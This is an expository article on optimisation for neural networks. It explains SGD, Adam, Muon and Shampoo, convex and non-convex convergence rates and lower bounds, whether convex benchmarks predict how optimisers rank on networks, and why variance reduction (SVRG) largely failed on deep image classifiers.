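# Convex benchmarks and deep-learning optimisers: what convergence results do and do not predict

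## Training a neural network as minimising a loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the function fit a set of data. The loss is a number that measures how badly the function fits, and the optimiser is the algorithm that changes the parameters, step by step, to reduce the loss. SGD, Adam and Muon are optimisers that differ in how many steps and how much computing time they need to reach the same loss. For a large model, that difference is worth a lot of money.

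Mathematicians understand optimisers best on convex losses, which are roughly bowl-shaped, but the losses of deep networks do not have that shape. Researchers still use convex problems to prove how fast an optimiser approaches the bottom of the bowl, and to run small experiments that show which optimiser gets there first. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) contains a convergence proof for convex losses, and its first experiment is logistic regression, a convex problem on which one can compare optimisers "without worrying about local minimum issues". The proof was wrong, as Schmidt (2026) notes in *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, but the Adam optimiser became extremely popular anyway. Schmidt, who has worked on both the theory and the practice of optimisation, recalls thinking in 2015 that the two were coming together, but the gap between them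 has since become enormous.

### Loss, gradient and step size

Write w for the list of all the parameters. The loss is usually an average over n training examples,

f(w) = (f₁(w) + f₂(w) + … + fₙ(w)) / n,

where fᵢ(w) measures the error on example i. For a network that predicts a quantity, fᵢ may be the squared difference between prediction and truth. For a language model it is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next.

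The gradient ∇f(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent, which goes back to Cauchy in 1847, steps the other way:

w ← w − α∇f(w).

The number α is the step size, or learning rate. It is hard to choose because the gradient describes the loss only near the current point. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, called the smoothness constant, meaning that ‖∇f(w) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L‖w − v‖ for any two points w and v. Any step size below 2/L then guarantees that the loss goes down (unless the gradient is already zero), and 1/L gives the largest guaranteed decrease in a single step.

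A parabola shows where the 2/L comes from. For f(x) = ½Lx² the gradient is Lx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − αL. With α = 1/L the first step lands on the minimum. With α = 2/L the factor is −1 and x jumps back and forth forever. With α = 2.1/L the factor is −1.1 and the jumps grow.

A loss with more than one parameter can have a different curvature in each direction. Schmidt uses a quadratic bowl with four directions, of curvature 100, 90, 10 and 1. L is the largest of these, 100, so a step size of 1/L is 0.01. At that step size, the distance to the minimum along the flattest direction shrinks by only 1% per step. The ratio of largest to smallest curvature, here 100, is the condition number of the problem. Much of optimiser design aims to move faster along the flat directions without diverging along the steep ones.

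### Mini-batches and gradient noise

Computing the exact gradient requires processing every training example at each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a random mini-batch of B examples, averages their gradients into an estimate g, and updates the weights by w ← w − αg. With a billion training examples, a step that uses one of them takes a billionth of the computation of an exact-gradient step. The estimate is right on average but noisy. Its variance is σ²/B, where σ² is the variance of single-example gradients around the true gradient.

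What the noise costs is visible in the guarantee for one step. The expected loss after an SGD step is at most

f(w) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f(w)‖² + (α²L/2)(σ²/B).

The middle term is the progress that exact gradient descent would make, and the last term is the progress lost to noise. Together they give a net decrease as long as α is less than 2/L divided by 1 + σ²/(B‖∇f(w)‖²). This bound is close to the noise-free limit of 2/L when the gradient is large compared with the noise, but α must be very small when the noise is much larger than the gradient.

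Training therefore tends to have two phases. In the early, gradient-dominated phase, the gradient is large and SGD behaves much like exact gradient descent, with curvature limiting its progress. As the parameters approach a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero, but the variation between individual examples' gradients need not. In this noise-dominated phase, a constant step size leaves the parameters fluctuating around the minimum. A smaller step size shrinks the region in which they fluctuate, but they take longer to reach it.

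Large steps and methods that correct for curvature help in the gradient-dominated phase, while shrinking the step size, averaging over steps and enlarging the batch help in the noise-dominated phase. Using these methods in the wrong phase can do harm. For example, shrinking the step size too early wastes the period when large steps are safe. Choosing a learning-rate schedule, the rule that changes α during training, is therefore largely a guess about when one phase gives way to the other. Schmidt quotes the researcher James Martens, who thinks optimisation theory is only a bit relevant to practice, as calling the distinction between these phases the most important thing in the theory.

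*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) places the boundary between small-batch and large-batch training roughly where the variance of the gradient estimate is on the same scale as the gradient itself. Below that point, a larger batch reduces the number of steps almost proportionally, and above it the extra examples are mostly wasted. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) calls the same large-batch regime "curvature dominated". *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) gives a simple formula from this line of work, in which a step with batch size b achieves a fraction 1/(1 + b_noise/b) of the best possible decrease in loss, where b_noise is the noise scale of the problem. A batch equal to the noise scale gets half of the possible decrease, and one ten times smaller gets about 9%. The noise scale rises as the loss falls, so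 a batch that was more than large enough at the start of a run can be too small by the end.

The exception is a model that can fit every training example perfectly. All the single-example gradients then vanish at the minimum, so the noise disappears and the second phase never begins. Some vision models come close to this, but language models do not, because most sentences can continue with more than one reasonable next word.

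### What the main optimisers do

Momentum and Adam use the same noisy gradient g as plain SGD, but process it before updating the parameters. In the table, all operations act on each parameter separately, and m and v start at zero.

| Optimiser | What it carries over between steps | Step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | nothing | w ← w − αg |
| SGD with momentum | m ← βm − αg | w ← w + m |
| Adam | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² | w ← w − α·m̂/(√v̂ + ε) |

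Momentum adds up past gradients with fading weights. Along a flat direction, successive gradients point the same way, and with the common setting β = 0.9 the steps grow to as much as ten times the size of a plain SGD step. Along a steep direction, where the parameters overshoot and the gradient keeps changing sign, the contributions largely cancel. The sum also contains noise from past gradients, so momentum is mainly useful in the gradient-dominated phase.

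Adam keeps running averages m of the gradient and v of its square, and divides m by the square root of v. The hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero. After t steps, m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). Kingma and Ba's defaults are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. With these values, the first step would be about three times too large without the correction. The division removes the scale of the gradient, so multiplying the loss by a hundred leaves Adam's steps unchanged, apart from the effect of the tiny ε. No parameter normally moves by much more than α in one step.

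Schmidt simplifies Adam by setting β₁, β₂ and ε to zero, which makes the update α times the sign of each gradient entry. A parameter with gradient 10 and a parameter with gradient 0.001 then move equally far, whereas SGD would move the first ten thousand times as far as the second. Equal steps help if a small gradient comes from a flat direction in which the parameter is still far from the minimum, but they hurt if the parameter has already reached it. Practitioners now mostly use AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, separately from the gradient update.

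All of this treats the parameters as one long list, although most of them sit in matrices that map one layer of a network to the next. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the singular directions of each weight matrix's momentum but sets all the momentum's singular values to roughly one before stepping. *Shampoo* (Gupta, Koren and Singer, 2018) multiplies the gradient matrix G on the left by the inverse fourth root of a running sum of GGᵀ, and on the right by the inverse fourth root of a running sum of GᵀG, which damps the directions in which past gradients were large.

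Shampoo and Muon are closely related matrix-preconditioned optimisers. If Shampoo's sums contained only the current gradient, the fourth roots would cancel the singular values exactly, and the result would be Muon without momentum. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) describes that result as the orthogonal matrix closest to the gradient. In effect, Muon discards the sizes of the singular values, as the sign rule discards the sizes of single entries. Finding the orthogonal matrix exactly at every step would take a lot of computation, so implementations approximate it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, typically five according to *NorMuon* (2025). They use Adam for embeddings and other parameters outside the hidden matrices. AdamW is still widely used to pretrain language models, but *MeqMuon* (2026) lists the settings that the developers of Moonlight, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4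 used for Muon.

Gupta and colleagues intended Shampoo for deep networks, but they derived the algorithm, including its odd-looking fourth root, from an analysis of convex losses. When they tested it on deep networks, it converged considerably faster than the usual optimisers.

### Convex, strictly convex, strongly convex

A loss is convex if it never rises above the straight line that joins two points on its graph. In symbols, for any parameters u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

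f(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ t·f(u) + (1 − t)·f(v).

Every local minimum of a convex loss is a global one, so an optimiser that keeps lowering the loss cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Least squares and logistic regression are the standard examples.

Strict convexity replaces ≤ with < whenever u and v differ and t is neither 0 nor 1. This rules out flat bottoms, so a strictly convex function has at most one minimum. It may have none, as with eˣ, which keeps falling as x decreases. Strong convexity is a stronger condition, which requires the curvature to be at least some positive number μ in every direction at every point. For losses without second derivatives, the equivalent condition is that f(w) − (μ/2)‖w‖² is convex.

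The function x⁴ is strictly convex, with a single minimum at zero, but it is not strongly convex. Its second derivative, 12x², is zero at that minimum, so no positive μ bounds it from below.

This affects how fast gradient descent converges, as a run from x = 1 with a step size of 0.1 shows. On x², each step multiplies x by 0.8, so x falls below 0.1 after 11 steps and below 0.01 after 21. Each further decimal place takes about ten more steps. On x⁴, each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.4x², which approaches 1 as x shrinks. Reaching 0.1 takes about 120 steps and reaching 0.01 about 12,500, and each further decimal place takes about a hundred times as many steps as the one before. Both functions are smooth bowls with one minimum, and this difference in speed is hard to see from their graphs.

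Gradient descent is slow on x⁴ partly because its step size is fixed. A rule due to Polyak sets the step size α to the remaining loss divided by the squared length of the gradient, which requires knowing the minimum value of the loss in advance. On x⁴ it multiplies x by ¾ at every step and gets from 1 to about 0.01 in 16 steps. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024), in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, built this into a general method that mixes many short gradient steps with an occasional long Polyak step. Near a minimum, it is almost as fast on smooth functions that grow only like x⁴ as gradient descent is on strongly convex ones. So even on convex problems, slow convergence depends on the optimiser as well as the loss.

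Convex benchmarks are often strongly convex, which makes them the easiest kind to minimise. For example, Kingma and Ba's logistic regression on images of handwritten digits included a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and adding such a penalty makes any convex loss strongly convex.

### Why even a tiny network is not convex

Take the smallest network with a hidden layer: one input, one hidden unit and one output, with no nonlinearity at all. The first weight a multiplies the input and the second weight b multiplies the result. With a single training example, whose input and target are both 1, the loss is

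f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The loss is zero at (2, 0.5) and at (0.5, 2), because ab = 1 at both points. At their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), ab = 1.5625 and the loss is ½ × 0.5625², or about 0.158. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex function that is zero at two points cannot be positive anywhere on the straight line between them.

If either weight is held fixed, f is convex in the other. With a fixed, for example, f is a parabola in b, or constant if a is zero. The non-convexity comes from multiplying one adjustable number by another, which happens in every network with more than one trainable layer. Training only the last layer, with the earlier ones frozen, is a convex problem with the usual losses. Schmidt concluded in 2015, from optimisers for this fixed-feature case, that theory had caught up with practice, a judgement now described as misleading in the slides.

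For wider networks, the loss is also non-convex because the hidden units in a layer are interchangeable. Swapping two units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different point in parameter space but exactly the same function. One of Kingma and Ba's test networks had hidden layers of 1,000 units, so the units in each layer could be ordered in 1,000! ways, all with the same loss.

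If the loss of a network with one hidden layer were convex, averaging the trained network's parameters over all orderings of the hidden units would give a loss no higher than that of the trained network. In the averaged network, every hidden unit has the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights, so all the units compute the same thing and the layer does no more than a single unit could. Convexity would therefore imply that a one-unit network can fit the data as well as a thousand-unit one, so the loss cannot be convex when extra units improve the fit.

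### From the bowl to the network

The non-convexity of a neural network's loss does not settle how optimisers compare. Non-convexity describes the loss over the whole parameter space, but an optimiser encounters the loss only along its own path, and the loss may be close to convex around parts of that path. A convex problem also has no single ranking of optimisers that could carry over to neural networks.

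In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) proved that the better of two optimisers can depend on batch size, using a quadratic bowl with two parameters and noisy gradients. They compared SGD with Newton's method, which divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature there. In a flat direction, this speeds up progress but amplifies the noise by the same factor. With a fixed budget of examples, larger batches give fewer but less noisy steps. They constructed bowls on which SGD wins at a batch size of one and Newton's method wins when a single batch uses the whole budget, with step size and momentum set optimally for each method in both cases. They measured the same kind of reversal between Shampoo and a related optimiser in language-model pretraining.

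A report that one optimiser beat another on a convex problem therefore means little unless it gives at least the batch size and how the optimisers were tuned. Even if it does, and the comparison was fair, someone about to train a network still has to decide how strongly to favour the winner, and whether to expect the same ranking, a smaller gap, or nothing in particular.

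## What convergence rates prove, and the argument that they do not carry over

A convergence rate is a proved upper limit on the error remaining after a given number of steps. It holds for every loss in a stated class, such as all convex losses with smoothness constant L, including the worst one. Comparing two optimisers' different rates on the same class gives a theoretical ranking. The dispute is about whether that ranking predicts anything about training a neural network.

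### What one step guarantees

Most of these proofs start from an inequality called the descent lemma, which does not need convexity. Take any two points w and v. If the gradient stayed equal to ∇f(w) along the whole segment from w to v, the loss would change by exactly ∇f(w)·(v − w). The gradient can drift, but a fraction s of the way along it differs from ∇f(w) by at most Ls‖v − w‖. Adding up this drift for s from 0 to 1 produces a factor of ½, so

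f(v) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w) + (L/2)‖v − w‖².

Gradient descent sets v = w − α∇f(w). Substituting this gives

f(w − α∇f(w)) ≤ f(w) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f(w)‖².

This is the source of the 2/L limit on the step size. With α = 1/L, the loss falls by at least ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L).

### Rates on convex losses

A large gradient guarantees a large fall in the loss, but a small gradient is ambiguous. The parameters may be near the minimum, or they may be on a flat stretch far above it. Convexity rules out the second case. A convex loss never dips below any of its tangents, so the slope at w limits how much lower the minimum can be:

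f(w) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(w)‖·‖w − w*‖,

where w* is a minimiser and f* is its loss. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, treats this as the key feature of convexity: information about one point has consequences for the whole function.

To derive the rate, let δ be the remaining error f(w) − f*, and let D be the distance from the starting point to w*. On a convex loss, gradient descent with α = 1/L never moves further from w*, so the gradient's norm is at least δ/D. Each step then reduces the error by at least δ²/(2LD²). This guaranteed decrease shrinks with δ, and after t steps the error is at most a constant times LD²/t. The sharpest version of this bound in Garrigos and Gower's *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) is LD²/(2t). Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as many steps.

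Strong convexity gives a better relation between gradient and error, ‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ 2μδ. Each step then removes at least a fraction μ/L of the error, so

f(wₜ) − f* ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ (f(w₀) − f*),

where κ = L/μ is the condition number. Each tenfold reduction now takes the same number of extra steps, about 2.3κ.

In 1983 the mathematician Yurii Nesterov found a method with a better rate that still uses only gradients. It takes an ordinary gradient step with α = 1/L, then adds (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) times the change from the point that the previous gradient step reached. *Convex Optimization* (2014), a monograph by Sébastien Bubeck, proves that the method's error shrinks like exp(−t/√κ) on strongly convex losses. The only improvement is √κ in place of κ, but it can be large. In regularised logistic regression, for example, κ can be as large as the number of training examples.

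When gradients are noisy and the step size α is constant, the average error of SGD over T steps on a convex loss is at most roughly D²/(αT) + ασ². The first term falls as α grows and the second rises. The bound is smallest when α is proportional to 1/√T, and it then falls like 1/√T, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many steps. In the table, ε is the target error (not the small constant in Adam), and the step counts leave out constant factors.

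| Method | Steps on a convex loss | Steps on a strongly convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | LD²/ε | κ log(1/ε) |
| Nesterov's accelerated method | D√(L/ε) | √κ log(1/ε) |
| SGD | 1/ε² | 1/ε, times a logarithm |

Garrigos and Gower list the same bound, up to constants, for SGD with and without momentum on convex losses. In these bounds, momentum has no advantage once the gradients are noisy, even though the loss is still convex.

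### An example with numbers

If the curvature of a strongly convex loss ranges from 1 to 10,000, then κ = 10,000, and gradient descent removes at least one ten-thousandth of the error per step. Reducing the error by a factor of a million therefore takes at most about 10,000 × 13.8 steps, or 138,000, where 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. The accelerated method needs at most about 100 × 13.8 steps, or 1,400, plus about 70 for a constant factor in the bound.

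Acceleration is so prominent in the theory because of hundredfold differences like this one. The size of the difference depends entirely on the condition number. With κ = 4, the same calculation gives about 55 steps without acceleration and 28 with it.

### Lower bounds

These step counts are upper bounds, and comparing them can mislead because one optimiser may have the better bound only because someone found a better proof for it. Proving that a method is the best possible also requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every method of some kind needs at least a certain number of steps on some loss in the class.

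Chewi points out that a single function has no interesting complexity, because the algorithm "output w*", where w* is the function's minimiser, minimises it in one step. That algorithm fails on any function with a different minimiser, so theorists require an algorithm to succeed on every loss in a class, and they count how many times it must evaluate the loss and gradient.

The standard hard case is a quadratic whose parameters form a chain, each interacting only with its neighbours. Every parameter starts at zero, and only the first has a non-zero gradient. The first step moves that parameter, which gives the second one a gradient, and so on down the chain. After t steps, any method that moves only along combinations of past gradients has moved at most t parameters, while the minimum requires all of them to move. Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* uses this to prove that the remaining error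 is at least 3LD²/(32(t + 1)²). Nesterov's method has an upper bound that also falls like 1/t², so no method of this kind can improve on that bound by more than a constant factor.

A similar chain gives a lower bound for the strongly convex case. With κ = 10,000, no such method can reduce the squared distance to the minimum a millionfold in fewer than about 350 steps on the worst loss. The accelerated method's 1,400 or so steps are about four times that bound, which leaves little room for improvement, while gradient descent's 138,000 are about 400 times the bound.

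The chain must have more parameters than the method takes steps, because the conjugate gradient method finds the exact minimum of a quadratic with n parameters in n steps. Arjevani, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir removed this restriction in *On Lower and Upper Bounds for Smooth and Strongly Convex Optimization Problems* (2015) with a lower bound that holds for a fixed number of parameters. The restriction hardly matters for large networks, which have far more parameters than training steps.

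### What remains without convexity

The descent lemma still holds for a non-convex loss with a finite L. Each step of gradient descent with α = 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L), and the total decrease cannot exceed Δ, the gap between the starting loss and its lowest possible value. The gradient norm must therefore be ε or less at least once within 2LΔ/ε² steps.

The theorem guarantees only a small gradient. The two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² has zero gradient at a = b = 0, where the loss is ½, although the loss at a = b = 1 is zero. Gradient descent started at the origin never moves, but it still meets the theorem's guarantee because the gradient there is zero.

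In general, no algorithm can guarantee getting close to the global minimum in a practical number of steps. Suppose a function on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. Chewi states that a deterministic algorithm that only evaluates the function needs at least ⌊L/(2ε)⌋ᵈ evaluations to get within ε of the minimum in the worst case, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 20 parameters and ε = L/20, that is 10²⁰ evaluations. The number still grows exponentially with d if the algorithm uses gradients or randomness.

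Without convexity, Nesterov's method loses its provable lead over plain gradient descent, even when the goal is only a small gradient. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent's ε⁻² rate is the best possible, up to a constant, when the only assumptions are a finite L and a bounded Δ. Neither randomness nor access to all higher derivatives improves this rate. If the second derivatives also change at a bounded rate, accelerated methods regain a smaller lead, needing about ε^(−7/4) steps. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly 180,000 steps instead of a million, before constants and logarithms.

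With noisy gradients, SGD needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ gradient evaluations. Arjevani, Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Their hard function is again a chain, but the noisy gradient reveals the next parameter only with a small probability, proportional to ε²/σ². The algorithm therefore needs about σ²/ε² evaluations for each of roughly 1/ε² parameters, or about σ²/ε⁴ in total. On convex losses, the evaluations needed to handle the noise are added to those needed for the descent, not multiplied by them.

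The rate improves to ε⁻³ under the stronger assumption that the gradients of the same random example at two nearby points are close on average. Variance-reduction methods use this property by comparing such pairs of gradients, and Arjevani and colleagues proved that this rate is optimal under the assumption. Ignoring constants, the improvement reduces the number of evaluations from 10⁸ to 10⁶ for a target gradient of 0.01.

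Gradient descent also converges at the fast rate on some non-convex losses. The proof for strongly convex losses used only the inequality ‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(w) − f*), known as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which some non-convex functions also satisfy. Garrigos and Gower give the example x² + 3 sin²x. Its slope is zero only at the minimum, and it satisfies the condition, so gradient descent converges on it at the same (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ rate, with μ now the constant in the inequality. They warn that the condition is strong when it has to hold everywhere, but note that the training losses of wide enough networks satisfy it within bounded regions.

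### The argument against carrying the order over

The case for ignoring convex results when choosing an optimiser for a network has three premises:

1. A convergence theorem orders two optimisers only for the losses in its class.
2. The losses of deep networks lie outside the convex class.
3. Nothing else carries the order over from convex losses to networks.

The conclusion is that a win on a convex problem is not evidence of a win on a network.

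People draw either a strong or a weak conclusion from this. The strong conclusion is that convex results are no evidence about networks, so learning that Adam beat SGD on a convex problem should not change anyone's confidence about which will train a transformer faster. The weak conclusion is that convex results may be some evidence about how optimisers will rank on networks, but one still has to compare them there.

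Schmidt's tutorial, *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, collects relevant opinions from six researchers, although they concern optimisation theory as a whole and not only its convex part. Ben Recht comes closest to the strong version of the argument that convergence results do not carry over: "I'm skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything". Marta Skreta argues that datasets, augmentation, architecture and hyperparameters all need attention before the optimiser does. Jason Lee's view is compatible with theory, since he would rather see people try to understand optimisation in deep learning than propose new optimisers.

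The other three find it more useful. Like James Martens, Tasos Kyrillidis values the distinction between gradient-dominated and noise-dominated training, and he thinks almost every modern trick fits naturally into it. Martin Jaggi was pleasantly surprised that many classic optimisation questions had become central again this year.

Schmidt's own position is close to the weak version, and the tutorial contains evidence both for and against the usefulness of theory. Recent theory has produced optimal multi-step algorithms and an analysis of the classical BFGS method, but these have had little effect on practice. Over the same period, Adam, AdamW, Muon and the cosine learning-rate schedule changed practice without a proof to support them. Conferences rejected the AdamW paper three times, and the final review mentioned that earlier versions had lacked theoretical justification. Yet Schmidt uses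 the descent lemma to answer most of the tutorial's practical questions, from step size to batch size. He deliberately leaves out convergence rates, which he admits was hard. On this view, much of the theory is useful to practitioners, but the convergence rates are not.

### What follows from leaving the class

Network losses are indeed not convex, and some also violate the smoothness assumption. In the two-weight network, the curvature in the direction of a is b², which has no upper limit. No finite L bounds the curvature over the whole parameter space, so the theorems for smooth non-convex losses, taken literally, do not apply either. Schmidt notes that for such networks no constant step size is safe everywhere, although the curvature at any particular point is finite.

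A proof that optimiser A converges faster than B under certain conditions no longer guarantees that ranking when the conditions fail. The ranking may still be right, or at least better than chance, because whatever made A faster may still be present. For example, gradient descent is slow on an ill-conditioned convex function because it has to use one step size for both steep and flat directions. If a network's loss also has steep and flat directions, gradient descent can be slow there for the same reason, even if the loss is not convex elsewhere.

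Nagwekar (2025) makes the same mistake in a more pessimistic form. *Towards Guided Descent* treats the success of SGD and Adam on very large networks as a paradox, because classical theory should lead us to expect failure on losses so far from convex. But the exponential lower bound predicts failure only on the worst function in an enormous class, and the success of training suggests that a network's loss does not resemble that function.

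The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the premise that nothing else carries the ranking of optimisers over from convex problems to networks. This premise is about networks, so no theorem about convex losses can establish it. Its strong form is hard to believe. An optimiser that diverges on a parabola at every step size is unlikely to work well on a network, and some convex bounds even predict which learning-rate schedules work well on networks. However, a bad result on a simple problem does not rule an optimiser out. Schmidt mentions that Adam performs terribly on some simple functions, yet it remains difficult to beat on many tasks.

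### Worst cases inside the class

The method with the better convex guarantee can also be slower on a convex loss. An example is the earlier loss with curvatures from 1 to 10,000, assumed to be quadratic, with a starting point that differs from the minimum only along a direction of curvature 9,000. Each gradient-descent step with α = 1/L multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.1. The loss depends on the squared distance, so three steps reduce it a millionfold. Nesterov's method needs six, because its momentum carries it past the minimum. The guarantees for this reduction were 138,000 steps for gradient descent and about 1,400 for Nesterov's method. If the starting point differs from the minimum mainly along the flat directions, Nesterov's method is much faster.

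Wright (2025), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, gives two reasons why algorithms often run much faster than their bounds. The worst cases may be rare, or the assumptions may be far too cautious for most of the region the algorithm crosses. Using a single constant L for the whole region can be too cautious in this way. In logistic regression, the curvature depends on p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct label, and L is usually estimated from this product's maximum, ¼. Schmidt observes that once the model assigns a probability above 0.99 to every correct label, the product is below about 0.01 and gradient descent can take steps 25 times larger. Logistic regression is convex, so non-convexity does not explain this gap between theory and practice.

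Methods with better theoretical guarantees can perform worse in practice. The non-linear conjugate gradient method has a worse global guarantee than gradient descent, but Schmidt considers it one of the best off-the-shelf optimisers for problems without noise, and says it is usually better than Nesterov's method. Theorists have found repeating patterns of step sizes, such as 1.5/L, then 4.9/L, then 1.5/L again, that provably speed up gradient descent on convex losses. These patterns do not work very well in practice because they ignore the curvature at the current point.

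Non-convex theorems have the same weakness. The ε⁻⁴ lower bound implies that no method can beat SGD by more than a constant factor in the worst case of the class it covers, yet Adam beats SGD by a wide margin on language models. Both results can hold because the bound concerns a chain built so that the next parameter is hard to find, which is not a problem people train on in practice. Replacing convex theorems with non-convex ones would therefore not by itself give practitioners a reliable ranking of optimisers.

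Worst-case theory has still sometimes led to better practice. Wright describes how the search for a linear-programming algorithm with a polynomial worst-case bound eventually led to interior-point methods, which became important for solving large problems. The bound motivated researchers to look for a new kind of algorithm, but they then had to show that it worked well on real problems.

### Theorems and benchmarks

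The argument so far has been about convex theorems, which cover a whole class of losses. A convex benchmark is an experiment on a particular problem, such as running two optimisers on one logistic regression and recording which reaches a low loss first. Theorems and benchmarks support different conclusions and fail for different reasons, though people often cite them together as "convex results".

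A benchmark measures actual speed, so loose bounds do not affect it, but it guarantees nothing about any other problem, convex or not. Chewi's one-step algorithm is the extreme case, since it does perfectly on one problem and is useless on others. Tuning an optimiser heavily on a single benchmark has a milder version of the same effect. The error in the convergence proof in Kingma and Ba's paper removed the theorem's support for Adam but did not change the result of the logistic regression experiment, which shows how independent the two kinds of evidence are.

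The premise about classes of losses is therefore irrelevant to a benchmark, which never covered a class. Its value as evidence depends on how similar the new problem is to the one tested, and convexity is only one respect in which problems differ. The noise, the spread of curvature, the starting point and the accuracy required can all matter as much. A small logistic regression with exact gradients may be a worse guide to a large one with noisy gradients than a small network would be. How far convex benchmarks can be trusted for networks depends on how often the two rank optimisers the same way, which can be measured by running the same optimisers on both.

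## Optimisers whose ranking changes between convex problems and networks

In at least four well-known cases, an optimiser's advantage on convex problems shrinks, vanishes or reverses on neural networks. The cases concern variance reduction, the AMSGrad fix to Adam, the choice between SGD and adaptive methods, and Newton's method together with textbook step sizes for SGD. Non-convexity directly causes only a small part of these differences.

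### Variance reduction

Variance reduction tries to remove the noise that slows SGD down near a minimum, without processing the whole dataset at every step. The simplest version is SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient), which Johnson and Zhang published in 2013. It stores a snapshot w̃ of the parameters, usually once per pass over the data, and computes the exact gradient ∇f(w̃) there. Each later step draws a random example i and updates

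w ← w − α[∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fᵢ(w̃) + ∇f(w̃)].

The last two terms are a correction that averages to zero over the examples, so the step still matches the full-gradient step on average. If example i has an unusually large gradient at w, it probably had one at w̃ too, and the subtraction cancels most of the deviation. As w and w̃ both approach the minimum, the two gradients of example i become equal and the noise disappears, so the step size does not have to shrink.

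On a smooth, strongly convex loss with n training examples and condition number κ, SVRG needs on the order of (n + κ) log(1/ε) single-example gradients to reach error ε. Exact gradient descent needs on the order of nκ log(1/ε), and SGD needs about 1/ε. When n and κ are both 10,000, gradient descent needs about 5,000 times as many single-example gradients as SVRG, ignoring constants.

Defazio and Bottou (2018), in *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*, tested SVRG on image classifiers after removing some practical obstacles. Training pipelines usually crop and flip each image at random, so an image would look different at the snapshot and at the later step, and its two gradients would no longer match. So they used the same crop and flip for both. They also stopped the snapshot computations from corrupting the running averages of batch normalisation, which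 rescales a layer's outputs using the statistics of the current mini-batch, and left out dropout, which switches off random units.

Defazio and Bottou then measured the variance of SVRG's gradient estimate relative to SGD's in the four networks, all trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. If ∇fᵢ(w) and ∇fᵢ(w̃) have the same variance and correlation ρ, this ratio is 2(1 − ρ). The correction therefore reduces the variance only if ρ exceeds ½, and with no correlation it doubles the variance. An SVRG step also takes about three times as much computation as an SGD step once the snapshots are included, so they considered SVRG worthwhile only at a ratio below 1/3, which requires ρ above 5/6.

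| Network | Parameters | SVRG's variance relative to SGD's, early in training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, modernised | 62,000 | between a quarter and a half |
| ResNet-18, scaled down | 69,000 | somewhat lower for part of each epoch |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | higher for most of each epoch |
| DenseNet-40-36 | 1.5 million | higher for most of each epoch |

Until the step size was first cut, at epoch 150, SVRG only halved the variance on the two large networks even when the snapshot was just 1,000 images old. An epoch (one pass over the data) has 50,000 images, and 11% of the way through it, SVRG's variance was already higher than SGD's. Taking a snapshot every 1,000 images would have made training about ten times slower than with SGD.

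The test errors matched these measurements. SVRG converged slightly faster than SGD on LeNet but slightly slower on DenseNet and on a full-sized ResNet-18 trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset. These comparisons were made per epoch, so they did not account for SVRG's extra computation. Defazio and Bottou also trained a ResNet-50 with SGD and switched to SVRG after 20, 40, 60 or 80 epochs, but this did not improve the final accuracy.

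To find out why, they compared how far the parameters moved from the snapshot with how much the gradient changed per unit of distance. The gradient changed at a very similar rate in LeNet and DenseNet, but DenseNet's parameters moved away from the snapshot much faster. The snapshot was therefore out of date for most of the epoch, and SVRG failed because it did not reduce the noise. Less noise would probably have helped, since earlier work on residual networks had found that reducing the variance up to 30-fold with larger batches allowed proportionally larger step sizes.

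Non-convexity does not explain SVRG's failure well, because SVRG worked on LeNet, whose loss is also non-convex. Theorems for non-convex losses also give variance reduction a better rate, ε⁻³ instead of ε⁻⁴, so someone who relied on them would have made the same wrong prediction. So would someone who relied on experiments with small networks, since several papers had reported good results for SVRG on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Defazio and Bottou concluded that MNIST is a bad test for optimisers.

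### A partial comeback

In *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that deeper networks need a weaker version of SVRG's correction, and they multiplied the correction by a coefficient that decreases during training. Their method reached a lower training loss than both SGD and standard SVRG on several architectures and image datasets.

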